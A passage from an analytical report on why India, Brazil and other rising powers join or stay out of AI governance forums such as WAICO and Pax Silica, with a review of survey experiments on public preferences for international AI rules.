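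The conduct of India's rivals seems to have had little effect on its decisions about the REAIM texts. China endorsed the first text in 2023 and Pakistan endorsed the third in 2026, but India endorsed neither. If India had mainly been waiting for its rivals to accept restraint, one of those endorsements might have shifted its position. This evidence is limited, since the two rivals never endorsed the same text and a voluntary text would not have bound them anyway.

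The simplest explanation for India's choices on military AI is that it has two nuclear-armed neighbours with which it has fought wars, and its armed forces want to develop AI before anyone sets limits. This also fits its cooperation on texts about civilian AI, which do not restrict its armed forces. India's ties to the United States do not explain these choices, since it also did not join the American declaration in 2023.

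### India and WAICO

Several reports say that India would welcome China's organisation without joining it, but they need careful dating. The undated Outlook Business article, which draws on the Economic Times, previews Prime Minister Modi's trip to a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a mainly Asian security group, in Tianjin. The summit opened on 31 August 2025, so the article's unnamed officials were discussing a proposal with no published rules, almost a year before WAICO's founders signed anything.

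- **July 2025:** China proposes the organisation.
- **August 2025:** Indian officials say that India could support a friendly reference to it in the SCO's declaration, but would stop short of membership.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit and joins Pax Silica, the American-led group on semiconductor supply chains.
- **Mid-July 2026:** India sends a delegation led by a civil servant to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and does not sign the WAICO agreement.
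- **September 2026:** India hosts the BRICS summit.

Indian officials had ruled out joining WAICO six months before India entered Pax Silica, which counts against the idea that the American group kept India out. Dinamalar, a Tamil newspaper, reported in July 2026 that people were giving India's membership of Pax Silica as the reason. But India did not plan to join WAICO even in August 2025, when its relations with Washington were poor. The United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% that month, while Modi was preparing for his first visit to China in seven years. Closeness to the United States can therefore hardly be the main reason, though Pax Silica may still have reinforced a decision that India had made on other grounds.

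Rivalry with China fits the dates better. India's World attributes the decision to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of India-China relations. An opinion writer in The Week, an Indian magazine, suggests security concerns and adds that India may have been uncomfortable with a body that presents itself as an alternative to Western frameworks. Both explanations are informed guesses. The officials in the Outlook Business article did not mention a Chinese threat, though they would be unlikely to do so days before their prime minister met President Xi.

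India has refused to join WAICO, but Indian companies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to India's World, executives quoted by Nikkei Asia said these models can cut the cost of running AI to about a tenth. India loses little by staying out because it gets this benefit anyway, so bargaining theories would predict its refusal. If China reserved its best models for WAICO's members, India would face a much harder choice.

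The Week's writer raises a different concern, that India may carry less weight when BRICS discusses AI now that four of the group's five founding members belong to WAICO. China also plans to extend WAICO's work through BRICS and the SCO. But India belongs to both, and neither normally issues a declaration that a member rejects. One of the unnamed officials said in 2025 that India could press for international norms without joining the new body.

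Commentators often explain this mixture of choices as strategic autonomy, the freedom to pick partners issue by issue. The term fits India's record but is of little use for prediction, because it would fit equally well if India had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, or neither. Brazil's government uses almost the same argument to justify joining WAICO.

### The American offer

Pax Silica covers the supply of semiconductors, critical minerals and energy among countries that the White House regards as trusted allies, according to *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026), a report by Brazil's public news agency, Agência Brasil. Neither Pax Silica nor the AI Opportunity Partnership statement of June 2026 includes a safety commitment. Both can still affect safety talks, because a government that can get chips from one group has less need for the computing power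 that another group offers in return for following its rules.

At the New Delhi summit, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, openly stated the American aim: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips upwards. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, attacked digital sovereignty, which Brazil and the UN support. In an article summarised by Agência Brasil, he argued that countries building their own computers and models would only reproduce last year's inventions, and would gain more by using what American companies have already built.

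At least two rising powers joined Pax Silica early in 2026, the United Arab Emirates in January and India in February. Neither wrote its founding declaration of December 2025. This fits bargaining theories well, since both countries want advanced chips and were willing to join a group that others had designed. It also fits institutional status theory if a public invitation from the US counts as recognition, but the same two countries' refusal of the US invitation on military AI would then need explaining.

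India's membership is hard to reconcile with strict technological independence, and it carries the risk that foreign suppliers will cut off access. In June 2026, four months after India joined, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's strongest models. According to India's World, the department lifted the restriction once additional safeguards were in place. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warned that either American or Chinese suppliers could cut off access overnight.

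### Brazil

Brazilian officials were asking for UN-led AI rules well before China proposed WAICO. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, warned that AI could have serious consequences for democracy if a few actors controlled it without limits. He called for UN involvement and "adequate representation" of developing countries, according to O Mundo Diplomático, a Brazilian news site.

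Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, reported that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva urged the group to put governments back at the centre of the debate on AI, under the UN. The BRICS leaders took largely the same position in their July statement from Rio de Janeiro. China proposed its new organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai about three weeks later, so Brazil did not adopt this position to justify joining it.

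Lula has said that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires, and that governments need a system in which "all States have a seat". These views would help explain his reported reservations about the New Delhi text, since a summit's host chooses the guests and companies made the most concrete promises in New Delhi. Brazil still endorsed the text, which was easy to do because it is voluntary.

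WAICO meets Lula's standard better in one respect, because any state may apply and every member sits on its Council. It meets Vieira's standard less well because it is outside the UN, though Brazil's government can point to the UN Secretary-General's attendance at the signing and the clause on working with the UN. Still, a government that cared only about universality would have put its effort into the Global Dialogue, which already includes everyone.

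Brazil also had practical reasons to sign. During Lula's state visit to China in May 2025, the two governments signed a memorandum on AI that covers infrastructure, training and sharing experience with applications, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). Forum Macao, a Chinese-backed body for cooperation with Portuguese-speaking countries, reports that by July 2026 they were also talking more about cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Brazil therefore had a direct channel to Beijing before WAICO existed. Signing the WAICO agreement had few drawbacks and probably helped the rest of Brazil's relationship with China, which buys more of its exports than any other country does.

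The government denies that it has chosen a side. It says Brazil cannot depend on either a Chinese or a Western model and will talk to every initiative that could help it achieve digital sovereignty. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls the decision a hedge, a way to keep options open with both powers. Ettore Arpini, a Brazilian specialist in AI governance, told Agência Brasil that being able to move between Chinese and Western initiatives could make the country a key actor.

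Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a professor at the Federal University of ABC near São Paulo, was less optimistic. He said that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects, he would have to spend half on cloud storage from companies such as Amazon or Huawei. He thinks that unless Brazil builds its own infrastructure, it will not be able to absorb what China offers. If he is right, membership of WAICO could give Brazil another foreign supplier without making it any more independent.

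Brazil had signed the agreement but not ratified it by early November 2026, when China became the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). In Brazil, Congress must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, so the signature shows that Lula's government supported the agreement, but the country has not yet accepted it.

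Brazil's signature also reveals less than India's refusal, because Brazil joins so many civilian initiatives. On 16 November 2026 it joined another, the Antalya Pledge on AI, which Türkiye launched with two UN agencies at the COP31 climate conference. Its signatories promise to promote responsible AI, with attention to data centres' use of energy and water and to workers whom automation may replace, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos*. A government that accepts nearly every voluntary or inexpensive offer gives little sign of which it values most. Brazil's priorities will be clearer from where it later sends money, staff and draft texts.

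### South Africa, Indonesia, the Gulf states and Türkiye

South Africa and Indonesia both joined WAICO as founders, but probably for different reasons. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed for his country, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*. Brazil had also sent a domestic minister, Esther Dweck, who runs public management and innovation. These choices suggest that Indonesia and Brazil saw WAICO partly as a source of growth and better public services, though the host's preferences and ministers' availability can also affect who attends.

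Indonesia is also applying to join the OECD and is aligning some of its AI policy with OECD standards for its application, so it is hard to describe it as having chosen China's rules over Western ones. There is less published evidence on South Africa. Its relations with the United States had deteriorated so far that Washington boycotted its G20 summit in November 2025, so it had less American goodwill to lose by signing in Shanghai.

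The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had much more to lose. Both are building very large data centres with American chips, which they can import only under licences from Washington. Neither was on WAICO's summer list of members, although China is an important customer for their oil. Dependence on American chips is the most likely explanation, but this is inferred from their interests, not from statements by either government.

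Türkiye has sided with its NATO allies on military AI, but the Antalya Pledge shows that it also wants to lead. The pledge is hard to classify under either existing or new forums because it is a new text that Türkiye launched at a long-standing UN climate process, together with the UN agencies ITU and UNESCO. Türkiye's absence from the New Delhi list may have more to do with its relations with India than with AI, since it sided with Pakistan during the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

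Among these five states, WAICO membership is more closely related to security and commercial ties with the United States than to general attitudes to AI. The pattern does not hold for every other country. Kenya and Senegal cooperate closely with Western governments but still joined.

### Twenty interviews in four countries

Interviews may reveal reasons that officials omit from their polished public speeches. For *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS* (2026), Bernhardt, Savelli and colleagues, then master's students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, interviewed five people from each of Indonesia, Singapore, India and Brazil, and analysed national strategies, laws and draft laws. They wrote to about 200 people and found further contacts through early interviewees.

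The interviewees included campaigners, researchers, businesspeople and advisers. Few were in a position to know why a cabinet accepted or refused an invitation. Indonesia's five interviewees, for example, were a digital rights campaigner, a policy adviser, a company head who also works for an AI society, a doctoral researcher and a former trade minister. Brazil's included Eugênio Garcia, a serving diplomat and the country's technology ambassador.

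The students asked about national priorities, the capacity to govern AI, what drives policy, dependence on foreign technology, regional cooperation, and whether a "third way" exists between the leading powers' models. They did not ask why governments join or avoid particular forums, and they finished two months before the WAICO signing. Their evidence is therefore more about the conditions behind such decisions than about the decisions.

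**India.** Interviewees described a policy of "innovation before governance" in a country with no single AI regulator and too few public officials who understand the technology. They said the main motives were economic growth and independence from the great powers, along with competition with China and a fear of missing out. One interviewee, identified as Sharma, said there could be no sovereignty "until you have the right to have GPUs and chips", the processors that run AI models. This is a good explanation of why India would join Pax Silica, though he was not asked about it.

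**Brazil.** Interviewees stressed economic development together with privacy, data protection and other rights. Garcia, a diplomat whose government emphasises inclusion, said bluntly that geopolitics and technological competition were the main forces behind AI governance. Another interviewee, Zanatta, said it was unclear what digital sovereignty meant in practice. The interviewees saw little BRICS influence on Brazilian policy, so Brazil's BRICS presidency may have affected its diplomacy more than its laws.

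**Indonesia.** Interviewees described AI as a means to growth and complained most often about divided authority, scarce skills and dependence on foreign companies. They considered cooperation in ASEAN largely symbolic. Indonesia borrows from the OECD and the EU where that suits it, especially on risk.

**Singapore** is small and rich, and not a rising power in the sense used here, but it is a useful comparison. It depends on foreign cloud services and chips, as the other three do, but its institutions are much stronger. One interviewee said that its AI rules mainly serve to keep the trust of large foreign companies. Singapore had not joined WAICO by August 2026.

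Bernhardt and colleagues found no coherent third way in any of the four countries. Each borrows from American, European and Chinese models and adapts them, and the language of sovereignty is much stronger in official documents than in binding law. This finding is consistent with governments joining several forums, because a country that depends on several outside suppliers has good reason to maintain relations with all of them.

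The study cannot explain why India, Brazil and Indonesia chose differently on WAICO. All three depend on foreign technology and want more independence, but only India stayed out. It is also risky to generalise from the small, self-selected sample, as only about a tenth of those contacted agreed to take part. Some details are unreliable too, since at least two quotations appear under different interviewee numbers in different chapters.

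### Why the global South may not act as a bloc

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, presented the report at the World AI Conference in July 2026, the same week as the WAICO signing. They argue that the global South is unlikely to become an organised "third pole" soon because its members differ too much in what they can do, whose technology they depend on and what rules they want.

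In one analysis, a country's capability, measured by its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, limits the policies it can realistically choose, and its ideology and strategy decide among the remaining options. India can use its large market and public digital systems to gain influence, while a small island state may depend on templates from UNESCO or a regional organisation. By the count used in the analysis, all of Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American number.

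Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, rather than a bloc. In New Delhi, governments have already endorsed voluntary work on shared resources, and companies have promised better testing in neglected languages. India and China don't need to agree about who should lead for this cooperation to happen.

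The argument carries some extra weight because it comes from two scholars at a Chinese university, who might have been expected to present WAICO as the voice of a united global South but did not. They note that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories, and say that inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". That advice does suit China, however, which offers developing countries training and open models.

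Their emphasis on provision leaves open what governments want. Lula asks for a seat for every state and Shrivastava wants India consulted on safety rules, but India's choice of Pax Silica suggests that it values chips at least as highly as a say in the rules. A government can also want a seat because it expects to gain computing power from it. The countries in the WAICO dispute do not divide by capability, since Cai and Guan put India and Brazil in the same group.

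### India and Brazil compared

India and Brazil make a good pair for testing explanations based on status. Both want permanent seats on the UN Security Council, the clearest sign of great-power status the UN can give, and have campaigned for them with Germany and Japan. They also share much of their history in international forums, from their abstentions on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 to membership of BRICS and GPAI.

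| | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent Security Council seat** | Seeks one | Seeks one |
| **BRICS and GPAI** | Member of both | Member of both |
| **New Delhi text, 2026** | Endorsed as host | Endorsed as guest |
| **US tariffs, August 2025** | 50% on many goods | 50% on many goods |
| **Border with China** | Long and disputed | None |
| **WAICO, July 2026** | Stayed out | Signed |

WAICO offered India and Brazil the same terms, but only one of them signed. Both also had the same reason to please Beijing, because China can block any change to the Security Council's permanent membership. A rising power's desire for status and an institution's openness and fairness are therefore not enough to explain why the two countries responded differently.

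A defender of status theory could answer that status is relative. India competes with China for leadership of the developing world, and joining an organisation that China founded and hosts would mean accepting second place to its main rival. Brazil has no comparable contest with China, so it loses no prestige by joining. This answer is plausible and fits India's readiness to host its own summit. But it explains the two countries' choices mainly by rivalry, and only slightly by Mukherjee's two features of an institution, openness and fairness.

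The main alternative explanation for India staying out of WAICO is security. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, and India may fear Chinese influence over technical standards that its own government and companies would use. Vietnam, however, joined WAICO two weeks after the first signing, even though it fought a border war with China in 1979 and still contests islands with it in the South China Sea. Vietnam is smaller than India, depends heavily on trade with China and doesn't seek to lead the developing world, so its decision to join doesn't show which explanation of India's choice is right.

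If China proposed an Indian head for the Secretariat, or a second headquarters in New Delhi, India's response would help show whether its main concern is rank or Chinese influence over its technology. A government concerned mainly with rank would have a strong reason to reconsider, while one concerned mainly with Chinese influence would still hesitate unless the offer also gave it real control over standards. China has made no such offer in public.

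India and Brazil differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate a single cause. India has nuclear weapons, a much larger population and an army that faces China directly, whereas Brazil has no hostile great power nearby and sells China much of its soy and iron ore. Their commitments also differ less than the signatures suggest, because Brazil has the standing of a founder but few of the duties until it ratifies the agreement, and India can already follow WAICO's work through BRICS and the SCO.

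## Surveys and experiments on public preferences

Researchers can isolate a cause in an experiment because they control what varies, which they cannot do when comparing India and Brazil. They cannot experiment on governments that are deciding whether to sign a real agreement, but several teams have experimented on members of the public.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people see two proposals side by side and choose one. A computer sets the features of each proposal at random, so one person may compare international safety rules written by governments with national rules written by companies to promote innovation. A single choice reveals little, because the two proposals differ in several ways. Over thousands of choices, however, the international and national proposals are alike on average in everything else, and researchers can calculate:

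*effect of international rules = share of international proposals chosen − share of national proposals chosen*

People chose exactly half of the proposals, so an effect of 10 percentage points means they chose 55% of the international proposals and 45% of the national ones.

A survey experiment in which respondents choose between invented proposals could separate the effect of a forum's age from the effects of other features that go with age in real forums. But it can only measure the effects of features that the researchers include, and respondents face no consequences for their choices.

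### Seven countries and three features

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 2,000 people in each country. A survey company questioned them online in December 2025. The proposals for regulating AI varied in three ways:

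- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national rules, or rules that many countries agree internationally.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks.

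A proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, while the preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each. These gaps slightly understate people's preferences, because each of the three features was the same in both proposals in three-sevenths of the pairs. People chose safety about 61% of the time when the proposals differed in purpose, and international rules about 53% of the time when one proposal was international and the other national.

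The table gives the country estimates in percentage points. Figures in italics are not significantly different from zero at the usual 5% threshold.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Africa** | +14.2 | *−3.0* | +7.0 |
| **India** | *+3.0* | *+1.6* | +5.4 |
| **Brazil** | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| **Germany** | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
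| **United Kingdom** | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| **United States** | +16.8 | +2.8 | *+0.4* |
| **China** | *+1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| **All seven** | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Brazilians, Indians and South Africans preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing, although Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare. Warfare is also the subject on which rising powers have endorsed the fewest texts.

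The main article presents the preference for safety as common to all seven countries and notes a lack of statistical significance only for China. According to the supplement, India's result also falls just short of significance. Both results become significant without the survey weights, which adjust each sample to match the national population.

India's results are the least certain for two further reasons. Only 47% of Indian respondents passed an attention check, the lowest share of the seven. Just 5% of the Indian sample had little formal education, so the weights count some of those people up to 17 times. By a standard approximation, the Indian sample of 2,060 is only about as informative as 300 people with equal weights. The international preference is still statistically significant, and dropping inattentive respondents from all countries barely changed the overall results. But 58%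 of the Indian online panel had higher education, so it may not represent the country well, even after weighting.

### Do publics in the leading AI powers resist international rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international governance because their countries dominate AI. Research on trade has found a similar link between public preferences and a country's competitive position. People in a leading country may reasonably expect international rules to constrain their country more than its competitors.

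The results from the seven countries offer limited support for this explanation. Five of the countries are in the top ten of the AI ranking that the study uses, and three of those five (Germany, India and the United Kingdom) preferred international rules. The explanation would therefore have to apply only to the top two, China and the United States, which gave different answers, with estimates 4.4 points apart. The American and British estimates differ by only 3.0 points, just short of statistical significance, so Americans may not differ from the British at all.

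China is also the only one of the seven countries that the study classes as a closed autocracy. Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government over companies. If they trust the state with most things, or think it safer to say they do, they would choose national rules in a survey even if China had no AI industry.

Regime type is not a complete explanation either, because Indians preferred international rules even though the study classes India as an electoral autocracy. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries and found more support for a world government in countries that were less powerful, less free or poorer. The finding on power fits Lundgren and Tallberg's explanation, and the finding on freedom makes it less likely that autocracy alone turns people against international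 rules. However, a world government is a much more radical idea than an AI agreement. The United States was also an exception even in this larger group of countries, as no version of a world government won majority support there.

People may also dislike international AI rules because a rival government would help write them. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. But trust in one's own government is common elsewhere too. In a Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries, described by Combs (2025) in *AI anxiety*, people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and trusted the European Union more than the United States or China.

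Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of AI power from the effects of political system, rivalry and national history. Surveys in Vietnam and Saudi Arabia would help, because neither is a democracy or a leading AI power. If people there also preferred national rules, political system would become a more likely explanation than AI power.

Preferring national rules also does not necessarily mean preferring weak ones. On a 1-to-7 scale of agreement that AI needs regulation, Chinese respondents had the highest average, at 5.59, and Indian respondents the lowest, at 4.77.

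### Who writes the rules and who holds power

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested a choice closer to the one governments face. In mid-2024 they showed proposals for international AI agreements to 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in how many countries took part (from 40 to 160), who wrote the text (the UN, the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together), who, if anyone, enforced it, and which risk it covered.

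Gallego and colleagues' presentation summarises the results without exact estimates. People's strongest preference was for wide participation. In every country studied, they favoured agreements written by the UN, and they also supported some kinds of enforcement. Agreements on personal data were the most popular, although more people named autonomous weapons or job losses as their top concern. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect rules on data to work better.

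Indians apparently preferred a UN text to one written jointly by India and Brazil. This suggests that they did not mainly want India to lead, though sharing the lead with Brazil may not have felt like Indian leadership. The experiment varied the number of participating countries separately, so the UN's large membership cannot fully explain its popularity. But the UN is also older, better known and less tied to one country than the alternatives, and the experiment cannot show which of these qualities appealed to people.

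In a conjoint experiment reported in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between versions of the UN with different rules on nine matters, including voting, vetoes, enforcement and funding. The survey took place in 2019 and had 7,610 respondents, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*. Respondents supported decisions that would bind all members on important economic and environmental matters. The least popular option in all six countries was to bind only the states that volunteered. Chinese and American respondents were therefore not hostile to international constraints in general, at least in 2019.

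OxPol, an Oxford politics blog, reported that Chinese, Russian and American respondents wanted to keep their countries' vetoes in the UN Security Council, while Argentines, Indians and Spaniards were significantly less supportive of those vetoes. Both groups favoured giving vetoes to other major countries. Ghassim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences depend partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. The UN's age cannot explain these differences, since everyone was judging the same organisation. The results fit both bargaining and status theories, because a veto gives a country both influence and rank.

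The clearest evidence that fair procedure matters to the public comes from McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*. In their experiments in Argentina, China, South Africa and Türkiye, support for taking part in the International Monetary Fund rose when developing countries had a greater say in it, mainly because people then considered its procedure fairer. Mukherjee's theory also stresses fairness, but these respondents were reacting to a greater say for developing countries as a group, which is closer to a wish for justice than for status.

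### The nearest tests of old against new

None of these experiments varies a forum's age separately from its other features. The closest work compares the World Bank, founded in 1944, with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in 2016 with China as its largest shareholder.

In *Politicising International Organisations as Geopolitical Tools*, Schweinberger (2024) asked 2,104 people in the United States and China whether their country should give the World Bank more money. Everyone read that the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank was newly created. Some also read that China had led its creation in 2016, others that the United States had led the World Bank's creation in 1944, and others read both. American support for the World Bank rose significantly only among people who had read about both countries' roles. Chinese support was much higher to begin with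 and fell slightly, mostly when the text mentioned American leadership.

The founding dates always appeared with the sponsor's name, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an institution's age from the effect of its sponsor. But the same information moved the two publics in different directions, which a general preference for old or new institutions would not explain.

Deo, Hallerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Responses to the Rise of (Multilateral) Chinese Finance*, interviewed 2,572 people in four Indian cities about an imaginary road-safety project. The local government would pay for it alone or with one of the two banks, and some people also heard where the bank had its headquarters. Approval and trust fell significantly when the interviewer mentioned Beijing, but not Washington. When no location was mentioned, the AIIB did not score significantly worse than the local government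 alone. Chinese sponsorship therefore seems to matter to these respondents, but these results give no evidence that the bank's newness does.

The Indian government behaved differently. Deo and colleagues note that India joined the AIIB quickly, as a useful source of money for infrastructure, and had become its largest borrower by October 2023. This matters for explaining India's absence from WAICO because it shows that India has been willing to join a new institution in which China has the most power. Bargaining theories would explain the different decisions by the large loans the AIIB offered. India also joined the bank before the deadly border clash with China in 2020, and might have decided differently afterwards.

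In *Seeing Red?*, Cho and Kim (2026) separate the institution from its leader more cleanly. They describe the same project to five groups, naming a different funder to each: an unnamed development bank, the AIIB, the AIIB with a Chinese president, the World Bank, or the World Bank with an American president. A pilot in Bangladesh with 355 usable responses found no general penalty for Chinese leadership. Among people who knew more about China as a lender, mentioning the Chinese president lowered the bank's expected effectiveness, but the sample is too small for this result to be reliable. The contrast with India suggests that relations with China may matter more than a general distrust of Chinese-led institutions.

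### From publics to governments

Public preferences predict governments' choices poorly. Indians and Brazilians favoured international AI rules by similar margins, but of the two governments, only Brazil's joined WAICO. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while their government founded an international organisation.

Officials may also think differently from the people they represent. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, but the two groups did not differ significantly on national or international rules. The weaker preference for safety fits loosely with the UN consultation in which governments put capacity-building ahead of safety. But most well-paid professionals have never negotiated an agreement, so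 they are a poor substitute for diplomats. Geith notes in *The Institutional Design of International Organizations in the Global Governance of AI* that researchers know little about what state officials want from AI institutions.

### A possible experiment on officials

An experiment on officials would test the theories more directly. Researchers could recruit people who advise on international agreements in the foreign, digital and defence ministries of India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. Each would see eight pairs of invented AI safety agreements and say which agreement in each pair they would advise their government to join.

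Every agreement would have the same promise (for example, to report serious AI accidents within thirty days), number of members and voting rule. The organisations would need invented names, because officials would infer all of an organisation's features at once from a real name such as WAICO or the OECD. Four features would vary at random.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| **Age of the forum** | Founded decades ago; founded this year |
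| **Part in drafting** | Drafts from the start; comments on a draft; receives the final text |
| **Leadership rights** | None; a turn as ceremonial chair; a turn as chair with control of the agenda |
| **Sponsor** | United States; China; Switzerland |

The ceremonial chair is included to separate status from influence, since it gives no power over the text. Some officials might still expect it to bring informal influence, so the researchers should ask about this.

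| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Officials prefer the older forum when everything else is equal | Jupille and colleagues' view that familiar institutions feel less risky |
| Drafting and control of the agenda raise support, but the ceremonial chair does not | Bargaining theories |
| The ceremonial chair also raises support | Institutional status theory |
| Indian officials avoid Chinese sponsorship and Brazilian officials do not | Rivalry or security |

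If the last result appeared, the researchers could test whether Indian officials would object less to a Chinese-sponsored forum if India had a turn as ceremonial chair. If so, that would suggest their objections had more to do with rank than security.

A forum's age might also matter indirectly if officials assume that old organisations have closed leadership. To test this, half of the officials could see only the forum's age and sponsor, while the other half saw all four features. If the first group preferred new forums and the second did not care about age, officials would be using age as a clue to who drafts and who leads.

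The main obstacle is finding enough officials. A sample of 100 officials from one country would give a margin of error of about 5 points either way for the effect of age, and somewhat more for features with three versions. It could detect an effect as large as the public's 12-point preference for safety, but not one as small as its 3-point preference for international rules. If only about a tenth agreed to take part, as in the interviews by Bernhardt and colleagues, researchers would have to approach about 1,000 officials in each country, more than many governments have working on AI diplomacy. Combining the four countries would halve the margin of error for the average effect of age, but would not make the comparison between India and Brazil more precise.
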